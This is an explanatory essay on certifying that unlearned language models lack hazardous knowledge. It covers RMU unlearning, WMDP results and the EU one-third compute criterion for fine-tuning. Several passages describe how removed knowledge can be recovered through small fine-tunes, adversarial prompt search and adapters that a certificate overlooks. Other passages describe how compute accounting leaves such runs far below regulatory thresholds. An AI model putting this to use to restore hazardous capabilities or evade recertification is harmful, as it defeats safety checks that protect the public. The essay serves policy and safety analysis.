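# Compute thresholds for recertifying unlearned AI models, and how little fine-tuning restores removed knowledge

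## What a removal certificate would claim, and what could end it

Machine unlearning is further training or editing meant to make an AI model lose specified knowledge while keeping the rest. Much of the work concerns privacy and copyright, where the goal is to remove particular data from a model. A newer use is for safety. Before releasing a model, developers try to remove knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network.

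People who rely on such a model might want more than the developer's word for it. An independent assessor could test the model and issue a removal certificate, a statement that a named set of model weights lacks specified knowledge under stated tests. But companies and hobbyists keep training models after release, and the statement may no longer be true of the changed model. A certificate therefore needs a recertification trigger, a rule for which changes end it until someone assesses the model again. One candidate is a threshold on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The European Commission published a criterion of this kind in 2025 for a different purpose. Under that criterion, a modification is significant if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

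### Weights, and what fine-tuning does to them

A language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it, using arithmetic on billions of numbers called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the predictions improve. The model's facts are stored in the weights, not in a separate table, and Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much the weights can hold. They invented people, gave each a random birth date, birth city, employer and other attributes, turned these into English biographies, and trained models from scratch on nothing else. Because they had made up the facts, they could calculate the minimum number of bits a model must hold to get as many right as it did. The models held about 2 bits per parameter when training had presented each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit after 100 presentations. At the higher rate,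 a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain together.

Real training text is messier than this, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that mixing in junk text can severely cut the capacity for useful facts. How densely the models store facts matters more here. The models lost no knowledge when every weight was rounded to 8 bits, so they were using about a quarter of the theoretical maximum, and Allen-Zhu and Li infer that knowledge must be stored compactly across all layers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises other work that gives a more local picture, in which certain layers act like a lookup memory and researchers could locate and edit individual facts. Both pictures can be right, but neither makes it easy to delete a whole subject, since that presumably means removing thousands of facts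 stored among everything else the model can do.

Fine-tuning is more training, on a smaller and usually more specialised dataset, starting from a finished model. In full fine-tuning every weight can move. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Where the original model multiplies its input by a weight matrix W₀, the adapted model multiplies it by

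W₀ + BA

where B is a tall, thin matrix and A a short, wide one. Take a matrix 12,288 numbers on a side, the size found in the 2020 model GPT-3. It has about 151 million entries. With B four columns wide and A four rows high, the add-on has about 98,000. For GPT-3 as a whole, Hu and colleagues cut the file that stores a fine-tune from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

Someone using an adapter can leave the certified file unchanged and load a 35-megabyte adapter file beside it. A certificate that names only the large file would still match what is on the disk, even though the running model has changed. The user can also add BA into W₀ to get a new full-sized file, and subtract it again later. A certificate therefore has to define "the weights" as everything that is loaded when the model runs.

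### Unlearning by RMU

The thorough way to remove knowledge is to delete the training documents it came from and retrain from scratch, which is very expensive for a large model. Approximate unlearning avoids that expense. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025) defines its aim as a model within a bounded error of the one that retraining would have produced.

In practice many methods aim at something easier to measure. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, is a good example, and Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it for hazardous knowledge specifically. As text passes through a model, each layer turns each token (a word or part of one) into a list of numbers, its activations, and hands them to the next layer. These are the model's internal representations of the text. RMU is itself a kind of fine-tuning. It wrecks the activations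 on hazardous text and holds them steady on ordinary text, by minimising the sum of two quantities. The first is the forget loss:

L_forget = average over hazardous tokens of ‖M_updated(t) − c·u‖²

Here M_updated(t) is the activation of token t in the model under training, at one chosen layer; u is a random direction, fixed at the start; and c is a scaling factor. Pushing this loss down drives every hazardous token towards the same large and meaningless vector, which later layers struggle to process. The second is the retain loss:

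L_retain = average over ordinary tokens of ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖²

M_frozen is an untouched copy of the original model, so this term penalises any drift on ordinary text. The full loss is L = L_forget + α·L_retain, where the weight α sets the balance between the two terms. Li and colleagues used biology papers and passages about hacking from the code-sharing site GitHub as the hazardous text, and a collection of Wikipedia articles as the ordinary text. They changed the weights of only three neighbouring layers and tried runs of 150, 300 and 500 training steps, which is very little compared with a language model's original training.

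The first release of the work used a method called CUT, which pushed activations on hazardous text in the direction they would take for a novice in the subject. Further tests showed that the direction hardly mattered and that the effect came from making the activations very large. RMU simplified CUT by using a random direction instead. It therefore works by disrupting activations partway through the model, and Li and colleagues say that, because it alters only three layers, it may obscure knowledge more than it unlearns it.

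### What a WMDP score measures

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, and the evaluator takes whichever letter, A, B, C or D, the model rates most probable as its answer. A model that knows none of the answers should score about 25% by guessing, so a score of 0% would be suspicious.

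The benchmark is also a proxy. Experts removed questions they considered sensitive before publication, so it tests knowledge close to the dangerous material. To check whether the proxy is good enough, Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions they judged too hazardous to publish. One model's accuracy on those questions was similar to its accuracy on the public set, both before and after RMU. That is reassuring, but the check covered only one model and one subject.

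They applied RMU to biology and cybersecurity knowledge in three open models of the time. The last column shows MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects that also has four options per question.

| Model | WMDP biology, before → after | WMDP cybersecurity, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
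| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

These scores are easier to interpret with a rough correction for guessing. If a model answers a fraction k of the questions from knowledge and guesses blindly on the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. On that assumption, the share of biology questions Zephyr answered from knowledge fell from about 52% to about 8%. The remaining 8% is probably not just luck, because chance would typically move a blind-guessing score on 1,273 questions by only a point or so, and Zephyr's 31.2% is about five times that far from 25%. Some of it could come from clues in the wording of the options. Either way, an assessor would have to decide beforehand which score counts as "lacks the knowledge".

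The removal also damaged Zephyr's knowledge of ordinary coursework. Its score on the virology part of MMLU dropped from 52.4% to 25.9%, which is chance level, and its score on computer security dropped from 65% to 45%. A medical company that bought the model would have an innocent reason to fine-tune it on virology to recover the lost knowledge.

A model may contain knowledge that its multiple-choice score doesn't reveal, so Li and colleagues tried two further checks. They trained simple classifiers to read the right answers off the model's activations, and these did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for strings of text that would trick Yi-34B into answering one question on each subject. The search succeeded against the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500. Two questions is a small sample,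 and both checks leave the weights unchanged. When the same researchers fine-tuned an unlearned model on cybersecurity text, its performance came back. They placed this outside their threat model because a company that keeps its weights private can always apply unlearning after any fine-tuning.

### The certificate and its trigger

A useful removal certificate would have to specify at least the weights, the knowledge covered, the tests and the date. The weights are easy to specify, because a cryptographic fingerprint identifies a file exactly, provided it covers any adapters. The knowledge needs a testable boundary, such as "the biology that WMDP samples" rather than "dangerous biology". The certificate would also need to give the test scores and the kind of access the assessor had, because an assessor who can only type questions learns less than one who can inspect activations or train the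 model further. The date matters because extraction methods improve, so a model that passed every known test in 2026 might fail a better one a year later.

Choosing the tests would be the hard part. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) lists robust evaluation standards, formal verification and audit protocols with different levels of access among the essential components of effective unlearning. The tools are still immature. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* offers an auditing framework with five prompt-based strategies and a method that disturbs activations to look for traces of the removed content. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) treats auditability as one of four goals, alongside forgetting, retention and resistance to leakage, and finds that each existing method compromises on at least one. Google Research presented a statistical audit test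 in 2026, but Nachez reports in *Machine unlearning* that its published validations used synthetic benchmarks and physics data, and no large language models. The usual comparison between an unlearned model and a retrained one can also mislead. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) found in a controlled setting that it can favour methods that keep knowledge the test questions didn't cover.

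The technical literature already uses "certified unlearning" to mean something else. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (Pandey, Auddy and colleagues, 2026), for example, is about removing the influence of selected training data. That is a natural goal for privacy but a poor fit for hazardous knowledge, because a fact that appears in a thousand documents survives the removal of any one of them.

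The removal certificate discussed here is a proposal. A web search in late 2026 found no regulator or standards body that issues one, though a single search could easily miss a small or sector-specific scheme.

Suppose one did exist. The strictest trigger would end the certificate the moment any weight changed. It would be safe and simple, but it would also catch a shop that teaches a model to write emails in its house style, and every reassessment costs time and money. A laxer trigger spares the shop and takes on the opposite risk, that a model regains the knowledge and keeps its certificate. Much of the burden would fall on downstream modifiers, people other than the original provider (and not acting for it) who change a general-purpose model. They need a rule they can apply without expertise in biology and without running hazardous tests themselves. Compute has that virtue: anyone who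 pays for a training run can estimate how much it used. What compute leaves out is the content of the training and its effect on the model, and this is where the objection to it starts:

1. A certificate stays in force until some change to the model meets its trigger. This follows from what a trigger is.

2. A fine-tune on a few hundred examples falls far below any trigger set as a substantial fraction of the original training compute. This is a matter of arithmetic.

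3. Such a fine-tune can restore the removed knowledge. This is an empirical claim and the one most open to dispute, since it may hold for some removal methods and fail for others. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, report that a small set of loosely related text can "jog" an unlearned model's memory. They chose text that did not contain the answers to their test questions, so as to separate relearning, the return of old knowledge, from the ordinary learning of new facts.

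4. So a certificate can remain in force for a model that has the knowledge again.

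## The European Commission's one-third criterion

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks competently and which other companies build into their products. The provider is normally whoever develops the model and puts it on the market under its own name. But the Act has no rule for when someone else who fine-tunes the model becomes the provider of the result. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply one, the one-third criterion.

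### The rule and its fallbacks

A downstream modifier becomes a provider only by significantly changing the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The Commission's indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Exceeding a third is a sign that the change was significant, but the legal test itself has no numerical threshold.

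The guidelines set out the Commission's reading of the Act and aren't binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, and that each case will still need its own assessment.

A modifier applying the criterion needs to know how much compute the original model took, which the original provider may never have disclosed. If the modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of one of two fixed thresholds. Both are in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Above 10²³ FLOP, a model that generates language (or turns text into images or video) normally counts as general-purpose. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model is among the most capable in existence, which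 makes it a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" and gives its provider extra duties. Systemic risks are, roughly, large-scale harms to health, security or society that are specific to the most advanced models.

| What the modifier knows about the original model | Compute above which the modification meets the criterion |
|---|---|
| Its training compute, at least as an estimate | One third of that amount |
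| Nothing usable, but the model has systemic risk | One third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Nothing usable, and the model has no systemic risk | One third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP |

The fallbacks usually make the rule stricter. If a model needed 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, just under the line for systemic risk, a modifier who knows this can use 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP without exceeding the limit, while a modifier who doesn't can use only about a ninetieth of that. Occasionally the fallbacks loosen the rule. The Commission can designate a smaller model as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. If such a model took 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the fallback limit exceeds the compute used for its entire original training. These odd results may not arise often, because the Commission explains in an annex how to estimate compute from the hardware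 or the model's design. A removal certificate could avoid the problem by stating the original training compute.

The guidelines also have no rule for adding up successive modifications. Suppose one company fine-tunes a model using a fifth of the compute that originally trained it, and a second company does the same to the result. Each modification uses less than a third of the original compute, but together they use two fifths. Anyone using the criterion as a trigger would have to decide whether the count restarts with each new owner.

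### Why a third of the original compute

The Commission reasons by analogy with EU product law. Its handbook on that law, the Blue Guide, says a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type. By the same reasoning, not everyone who fine-tunes a model should count as a new provider. The Commission justifies the one-third figure only by saying that it expects a modification of that size to produce a significant change. It took advice from experts at its Joint Research Centre, but the guidelines cite no experiment showing why the threshold should be a third rather than a tenth or a half.

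It does explain why the threshold is relative. Training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data:

C ≈ k · N · D

where C is the compute, N the number of parameters, D the amount of data and k a constant. Modifying the same model with an amount of data D_mod costs about k · N · D_mod, so the ratio the criterion looks at is

C_mod / C ≈ D_mod / D

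The amount of data needed to meet the one-third criterion doesn't depend on the model's size. If a model was originally trained on 12 trillion tokens, a modifier would need to train it on more than about 4 trillion. Under a fixed compute limit, someone modifying a large model would reach the limit with much less data than someone modifying a small one. The Commission's stated aim is to treat models equally regardless of size.

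The criterion seems reasonable for deciding who must file documents, but strange as a test of whether removed knowledge has come back. If two models of the same size had the same hazardous biology knowledge removed, one after training on 3 trillion tokens and the other after 15 trillion, people could fine-tune the second on five times as much data before reaching the threshold. Perhaps knowledge is harder to restore in a model that was trained on more data, but nobody offers that as the reason for the rule, and there is no obvious reason to expect a fivefold difference.

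The Commission's other reasons concern the duties that a new provider takes on:

- Regulators and companies further down the chain may need to know how the model's properties have changed, which justifies the duty to document the modification.
- A modification this large will probably have used a lot of data, so the duties to have a copyright policy and to publish a summary of the training content become relevant.
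- If the original model had systemic risk, the modified one can be expected to present a significantly different risk, and the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen the difference in its own assessment.

Only the last of these is about safety. It also seems to imply that the original provider can foresee smaller modifications and should allow for them in its risk assessment. On that reading, the Commission has left responsibility for small fine-tunes with the original provider. Whether that works depends on how well the provider can predict what others will do to its model. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) are sceptical of relying on rules for upstream developers alone, because downstream developers can add to a model's capabilities or compromise its safety features, which can make such rules ineffective.

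The Commission says that few modifications may currently meet the criterion. It describes the rule as primarily forward-looking because it expects people to use more compute to modify models over time.

### Borrowing the criterion for certificates

The Commission's criterion is meant to determine who is responsible for a modified model, whereas a removal certificate concerns whether an earlier finding about the model is still true. Using the one-third figure to trigger recertification therefore repurposes it, and it would be unfair to blame the Commission if it works badly for that.

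The original purpose was clearer in the April 2025 consultation draft. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these rules) suggested that someone who modifies a model should become a provider only if the modification has a significant bearing on the reasons for providers' duties. For a model with systemic risk, that meant a significant change in systemic risk.

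Those duties are also usually fairly light. A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification, and the copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the new data. Modifiers from outside the EU generally also have to appoint a representative there. None of these duties involves checking whether someone else's safety test is still valid.

Models with systemic risk are a partial exception. A modifier who exceeds the threshold with one of these has to notify the Commission, evaluate the modified model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The new evaluation makes this close to recertification, but only a modification on an enormous scale triggers it. Setting the threshold too high also has different consequences in the two uses. When a fine-tune wrongly escapes the provider rule, the original provider still has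 its own duties, whereas one that wrongly escapes a recertification trigger leaves people relying on a statement that has become false.

The guidelines contain a closer precedent. A provider whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. If the Commission accepts the argument, its decision resembles a certificate, since it is an official finding that a particular danger is absent. The provider must notify the Commission again if any of the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the original information turns out to be seriously incomplete or wrong. Neither condition is a compute threshold. For a removal certificate, the equivalent fact would be that the model lacks the removed knowledge.

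The drawback of such a trigger is that somebody has to notice the change. A provider that fine-tunes its model and never repeats the old tests may not realise that the facts have changed. Still, the Commission made how long a favourable finding lasts depend on the grounds for that finding.

The AI Act has a different rule for finished AI systems, meaning products such as recruitment tools, which may contain a general-purpose model. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a third party whose modification results in a high-risk system may become the new provider of that system. High-risk status depends largely on what the system is for, so a change of purpose can affect that status even without any further training.

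### The developer's own training, and fine-tuning through an API

The one-third criterion applies only to downstream modifiers. The Commission has a separate rule for the original provider, based on the model's lifecycle. The lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, which builds the model's general abilities. It includes everything the provider, or someone acting on its behalf, later does to the model, even after the model goes on sale. Later training within the lifecycle never produces a new model in the Commission's sense, however much compute it takes.

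Borrowing the criterion for recertification, along with the definitions around it, would cause a problem because the threshold applies only to downstream modifiers. Suppose a developer removes hazardous biology knowledge from its model and obtains a certificate. A year later, it trains the model further on millions of recent biology papers, using half as much compute as the original run. This would exceed the one-third threshold if a downstream modifier did it, but no threshold applies to the developer. The definitions also count the versions from before and after the unlearning as one model, although the certificate is meant to distinguish them. A recertification trigger would have to treat the developer's own training like anyone else's.

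The Commission has reasons for the broad definition. Developers constantly compress models, merge their weights and train smaller models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. And even within a single lifecycle, the provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and mitigate risks continuously, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions. A careful provider would presumably notice if its model had regained a dangerous skill. Providers of other general-purpose models have no such duty, though they must keep their documentation up to date unless an open-source exemption applies.

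It can also be unclear who the modifier is. Some companies keep their weights private and let customers fine-tune through an application programming interface (API). The customer chooses and uploads the training examples, the company's servers change the weights, and the customer gets access to the resulting model without ever receiving the weights. In a footnote to the guidelines, the Commission says that this needs a case-by-case assessment, and that control over the weights may be an important factor.

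If control determines who counts as the modifier, then the company is the modifier, the fine-tune falls within the lifecycle of its own model, and the one-third criterion never applies. A customer could use any amount of compute without becoming a provider. This may be sensible, because the company is better placed to catch the problem. It can inspect the uploaded data, test the result or, as Li and colleagues suggested when they introduced RMU, apply the unlearning again after each fine-tune. But someone who downloads an open model and trains it on the same examples is a downstream modifier, and nobody else is in a position to check. The legal treatment would differ even though the same training could produce very similar weights in both cases.

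### Whether a small fine-tune could count anyway

A defender of the criterion might object that it still covers small fine-tunes. If a few hundred examples restore knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon, the defender would argue, the model's systemic risk has changed significantly, and the modifier is a provider however little compute they used.

The wording partly supports this reply. A significant change in generality, capabilities *or* systemic risk is enough, and the Commission presents the one-third figure only as an indication of such a change. In the parallel rule on which models count as general-purpose, the Commission says explicitly that a model below the compute threshold can qualify if it is exceptionally versatile.

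However, the rule on modifications contains no such explicit exception, and another passage suggests the opposite. The Commission lists the events that require a provider to notify it of a model with systemic risk, and says in a footnote that the list is complete for now. For modified models, the only event on the list is reaching the compute threshold. Someone who became a provider through a tiny fine-tune would therefore fall under a general instruction to notify the Commission but meet neither of the conditions that trigger notification. The drafters probably didn't have this case in mind.

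The Act's definition limits "systemic risk" to the most advanced models, which narrows the reply further. Zephyr-7B, one of the models on which Li and colleagues tested RMU, is small and several years old. Restoring its virology knowledge could hardly change its systemic risk, because in the Act's terms it has none. Anyone who considers the modification significant would have to argue that the model's capabilities had changed significantly, which is debatable when it has recovered one subject and is otherwise the same.

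Some providers of the most advanced models may argue that their model presents no systemic risk because they have put mitigations in place. The Commission already rejects that argument because the model still poses the risk and the provider must keep mitigating it. If unlearning counts as a mitigation, the risk was there all along, and a fine-tune that undoes the unlearning has arguably not changed it. The Commission could answer that unlearning removes a capability, whereas an ordinary mitigation leaves the capability in place and restricts its use. But researchers disagree about whether methods like RMU remove knowledge or merely obscure it, so the legal answer might depend on the removal method.

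Even if the reply succeeds despite these problems, the fine-tune is caught by judging what the model can do, and the compute figure contributes nothing. Someone has to test the modified model to find out that the knowledge is back, whereas a compute threshold was attractive because modifiers could apply it without running hazardous tests. The reply defends the Commission's legal test reasonably well, but it doesn't support using the one-third figure as a recertification trigger.

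Many modifiers will never consider this question, because the European Commission barely raises it in its FAQ. The Commission says there that people who modify a model become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they use more than a third of the original compute, and that this high threshold leaves most fine-tuning outside the rules. It warns that the threshold for general-purpose models is not an absolute rule, but it gives no such warning next to the one-third figure, only a general reminder later in the FAQ that each case needs its own assessment. A small company that read only the relevant answer would reasonably conclude that its fine-tune was exempt.

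Lawyers who advise such companies have stayed closer to the guidelines. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide from the law firm CMS, presents significant change as the main criterion. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), from the law firm Orrick, also states the significant-change test first, but then treats using a third of the compute as sufficient to create a "new" model. It leaves open whether a modification that uses less than a third could also be sufficient.

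### Changes since July 2025

In July 2025, the Commission published a draft whose content it had approved. Formal adoption had to wait until the text was translated into all the EU's languages, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) explained at the time. The adopted version reportedly has the reference C(2025) 7719 and the date 19 November 2025, and its paragraph numbers differ from the draft's. A footnote in the July draft also wrongly cites paragraph 60 for the one-third threshold, which is in paragraph 63.

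It is unclear whether the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) have been revised. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's bulletin from 30 July 2026, dates them to 18 July 2026 in one place and to 28 April 2026 in another. Either date would mean a revision or a replacement. But the bulletin describes provisions that were already in the 2025 text, such as the threshold of 10²³ FLOP, and the Commission's download page gives the publication date as 18 July 2025. Searches in late 2026 found no other sign of a revision. The July date is most likely a typo for 2025, but that doesn't explain the April date.

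Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. According to Mayer Brown's summary, it postpones the rules for high-risk systems, bans AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent, moves machinery under separate legislation and eases some burdens on mid-sized companies. The summary includes nothing on modifying general-purpose models, so the Omnibus probably left the one-third criterion unchanged.

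Enforcement has changed most. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before that date, a modifier that misjudged its status faced no fine from the Commission.

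The AI Office has also issued a newer FAQ that collects questions from webinars and consultations. In it, the AI Office explains that obligations may change with the level of modification and with operational control over the resulting system, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. That sounds closer to the original legal test than to a numerical threshold alone, and the mention of control fits the footnote about APIs. The AI Office also expects to rely mainly on technical discussions with companies and to use its formal powers if those fall short. A dispute about a small fine-tune might therefore be settled privately, without a public precedent.

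### How American bills count fine-tuning

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, set a fixed threshold for fine-tuning compute rather than a fraction of the original training compute. It would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Fine-tuning one of these would have produced a new covered model only if the fine-tuning itself took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Fine-tuning that missed either threshold would have produced a derivative of the original model, and the original developer's safety duties extended to derivatives. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the fine-tuning threshold is 30% of the original compute, close to the Commission's one-third, but for a model trained with ten times as much compute it is only 3%.

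California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, uses a cumulative compute threshold. A model is a frontier model once its total exceeds 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. New York's RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, had no separate threshold for fine-tuning, but it covered models distilled from a frontier model (trained on its outputs) at a compute cost above $5 million. Later amendments brought it closer to SB 53.

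SB 53 also requires a frontier developer to publish a new transparency report when it deploys a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model. This requirement looks more like a recertification trigger than any of the totals above, but the law doesn't set a compute figure for "substantially".

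## How much compute a few hundred examples use

An annex to the European Commission's guidelines gives the formula for calculating how far a fine-tune on a few hundred examples falls below the one-third criterion.

### The estimate

For dense language models that use the transformer architecture (the standard design), training compute is roughly

C ≈ 6 · P · D

C is the compute in FLOP, P is the total number of parameters, and D is the total number of tokens the model processes in training. A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. Mixtral-8x7B, one of the models to which Li and colleagues applied RMU, uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the formula overstates its compute.

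The factor of 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token in a training step. The forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, in which the training software works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about four.

The Commission counts text again each time a model trains on it. In one of its worked examples, a developer trained a model on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, and the Commission counts this as about 10 trillion tokens.

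Take a hypothetical model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

To meet the one-third criterion, a modification would need more than 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Now suppose someone fine-tunes the model on 500 examples of 512 tokens each, going through the set three times. The model processes 768,000 tokens:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 768,000 ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

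This is about 6.5 million times below the threshold.

The Commission also accepts estimates based on hardware, which multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. One of its examples assumes H100 chips, which peak at 989 trillion operations a second, running at half that speed. At that rate, a single chip would finish the fine-tune in about 75 seconds but need more than 15 years to reach the threshold. Small runs tend to use chips less efficiently, so the fine-tune might actually take a few minutes.

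P cancels when both runs involve the same model, so the threshold in tokens is a third of 15 trillion, or 5 trillion. To reach that with three passes over 512-token examples, the modifier would need about 3.3 billion examples instead of 500.

### Fallback thresholds and adapters

When the modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute, the Commission's fixed fallbacks apply and P no longer cancels. The table shows the same 768,000-token fine-tune applied to three hypothetical dense models.

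| Original model | Compute of the fine-tune | Threshold | Threshold ÷ fine-tune | Tokens needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion training tokens | 3.7 × 10¹⁶ | 2.4 × 10²³ | 6.5 million | 5 trillion |
| 7 billion parameters, training size unknown | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ | 3.3 × 10²² | 1 million | 790 billion |
| 400 billion parameters, training size unknown, systemic risk | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 million | 1.4 trillion |

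The fallback threshold for the 7-billion-parameter model is stricter, but the fine-tune uses only a millionth of the compute needed to reach it. Fine-tuning on 768,000 tokens would reach that threshold only if the model had about 7 quadrillion parameters.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the compute much less than the small size of an adapter suggests. Every token still passes through the whole frozen model, which takes 2 operations per parameter, and the training software still traces errors back through the frozen layers to reach the adapter, which takes about 2 more. LoRA skips only the calculation of adjustments to the frozen weights. On this accounting, it uses about 4 operations per parameter per token instead of 6, so the example fine-tune would take about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A modifier who counted only the adapter's parameters in the formula would get a much smaller number, but P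 is meant to be the total for the model.

The Commission's rules on what to count don't bring the total near the threshold either. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision. For a model without systemic risk, only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters counts. For one with systemic risk, the developer must also count the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, including discarded samples. If the modifier had the 8-billion-parameter model write 50,000 examples and kept the best 500, counting all of that generation would raise the total to about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than 1/500,000 of the threshold. Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) don't count, nor do experiments that contribute only through what people learn from them. Someone who tries 1,000 settings and keeps the best result can therefore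 presumably leave out the other 999 runs.

### Whether a lower threshold would help

The Commission accepts a provider's compute estimate if the provider judges it accurate to within 30%. For the example model, 30% is about 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly six million times the compute of the fine-tune. A modifier can still measure its own run separately, but in a cumulative total, such as the one in California's SB 53, the fine-tune would be too small to notice.

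Lowering the threshold enough to cover this fine-tune would also catch nearly everyone else who fine-tunes. The threshold would have to be about 5 × 10⁻⁸ of the original compute, or one part in 20 million. A shop that trained the same model on 2,000 of its own emails, at 300 tokens each and three passes, would use 1.8 million tokens and lose its certificate. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the high threshold spares most fine-tuning, which this lower one would not. Someone who restored the knowledge with 100 examples would still fall below the lower threshold.

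A threshold on any measure works only if dangerous changes tend to score higher than harmless ones. Here the harmless fine-tune used more than twice as much compute as the one on 500 examples, and raising or lowering the threshold can't fix that. With a threshold of one part in 20 million, a rule that any change to the weights ends the certificate would be simpler and would catch little more.

Unlearning is also a small modification by this measure. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compared twelve removal methods on an 8-billion-parameter model, running each for 125 steps with four examples per step. Each run therefore used 500 examples, about the same size as the hypothetical fine-tune. If a run that small can justify issuing a certificate, it is hard to argue that a fine-tune of similar size is too minor to end the certification.

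Adding up successive modifications, which the Commission's guidelines don't require, wouldn't help much either. It would take 6.5 million such fine-tunes to reach one third of the original compute, or about 12 years at one per minute, and the first one might already restore the removed knowledge.

### Why regulators use compute anyway

Compute thresholds are based on the assumption that more training compute generally produces a more capable model. They have several advantages for deciding which models deserve attention. Compute combines model size and the amount of training data in a single number, which the European Commission considers reasonably easy for providers to estimate. The Commission also thinks it infeasible to list every capability that would make a model general-purpose, and it wants conditions that many companies can check cheaply.

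Developers can also tell before a large training run whether it will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, because they have to reserve the hardware first, whereas they can't test capabilities until there is a model to test. If they foresee exceeding the threshold, they are expected under the AI Act to notify the Commission before training finishes.

Compute is also hard to dispute. People who agree on P and D will calculate the same figure, and an inspector could check it against the hardware bill. With tests for biological knowledge, teams may disagree about the questions, the prompts and the passing score. The Commission acknowledges that independent model evaluation is still developing and that evaluators may at first use inconsistent methods.

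The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". One of its examples is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters that took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train, which is below the threshold for general-purpose models. Another model has only 600 million parameters but exceeds the threshold because it trained on so many tokens that it used 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. The second model is unlikely to be more capable than the first. The relationship between compute and capability also changes over time, and the AI Act lets the Commission adjust the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. These faults are tolerable in a rule that allows exceptions and mostly has to separate very large training runs from small ones.

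Using compute as a recertification trigger has a more basic problem. Compute limits how much a model can learn from a training run. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, and a model usually has to be trained on a fact many times before it stores it reliably. Allen-Zhu and Li presented each fact to their models 100 or 1,000 times, whereas the example fine-tune presents each of its 500 texts three times. An already trained model may learn faster than one trained from scratch, but if it really contained no knowledge of virology, such a brief run would be unlikely to give it expert knowledge.

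An unlearned model already learned virology during its original training run. If that knowledge is still somewhere in the weights, fine-tuning only has to undo whatever stops it from coming out. The formula doesn't measure how hard that is, because the difficulty depends on the removal method and could differ enormously between two models with the same P and D.

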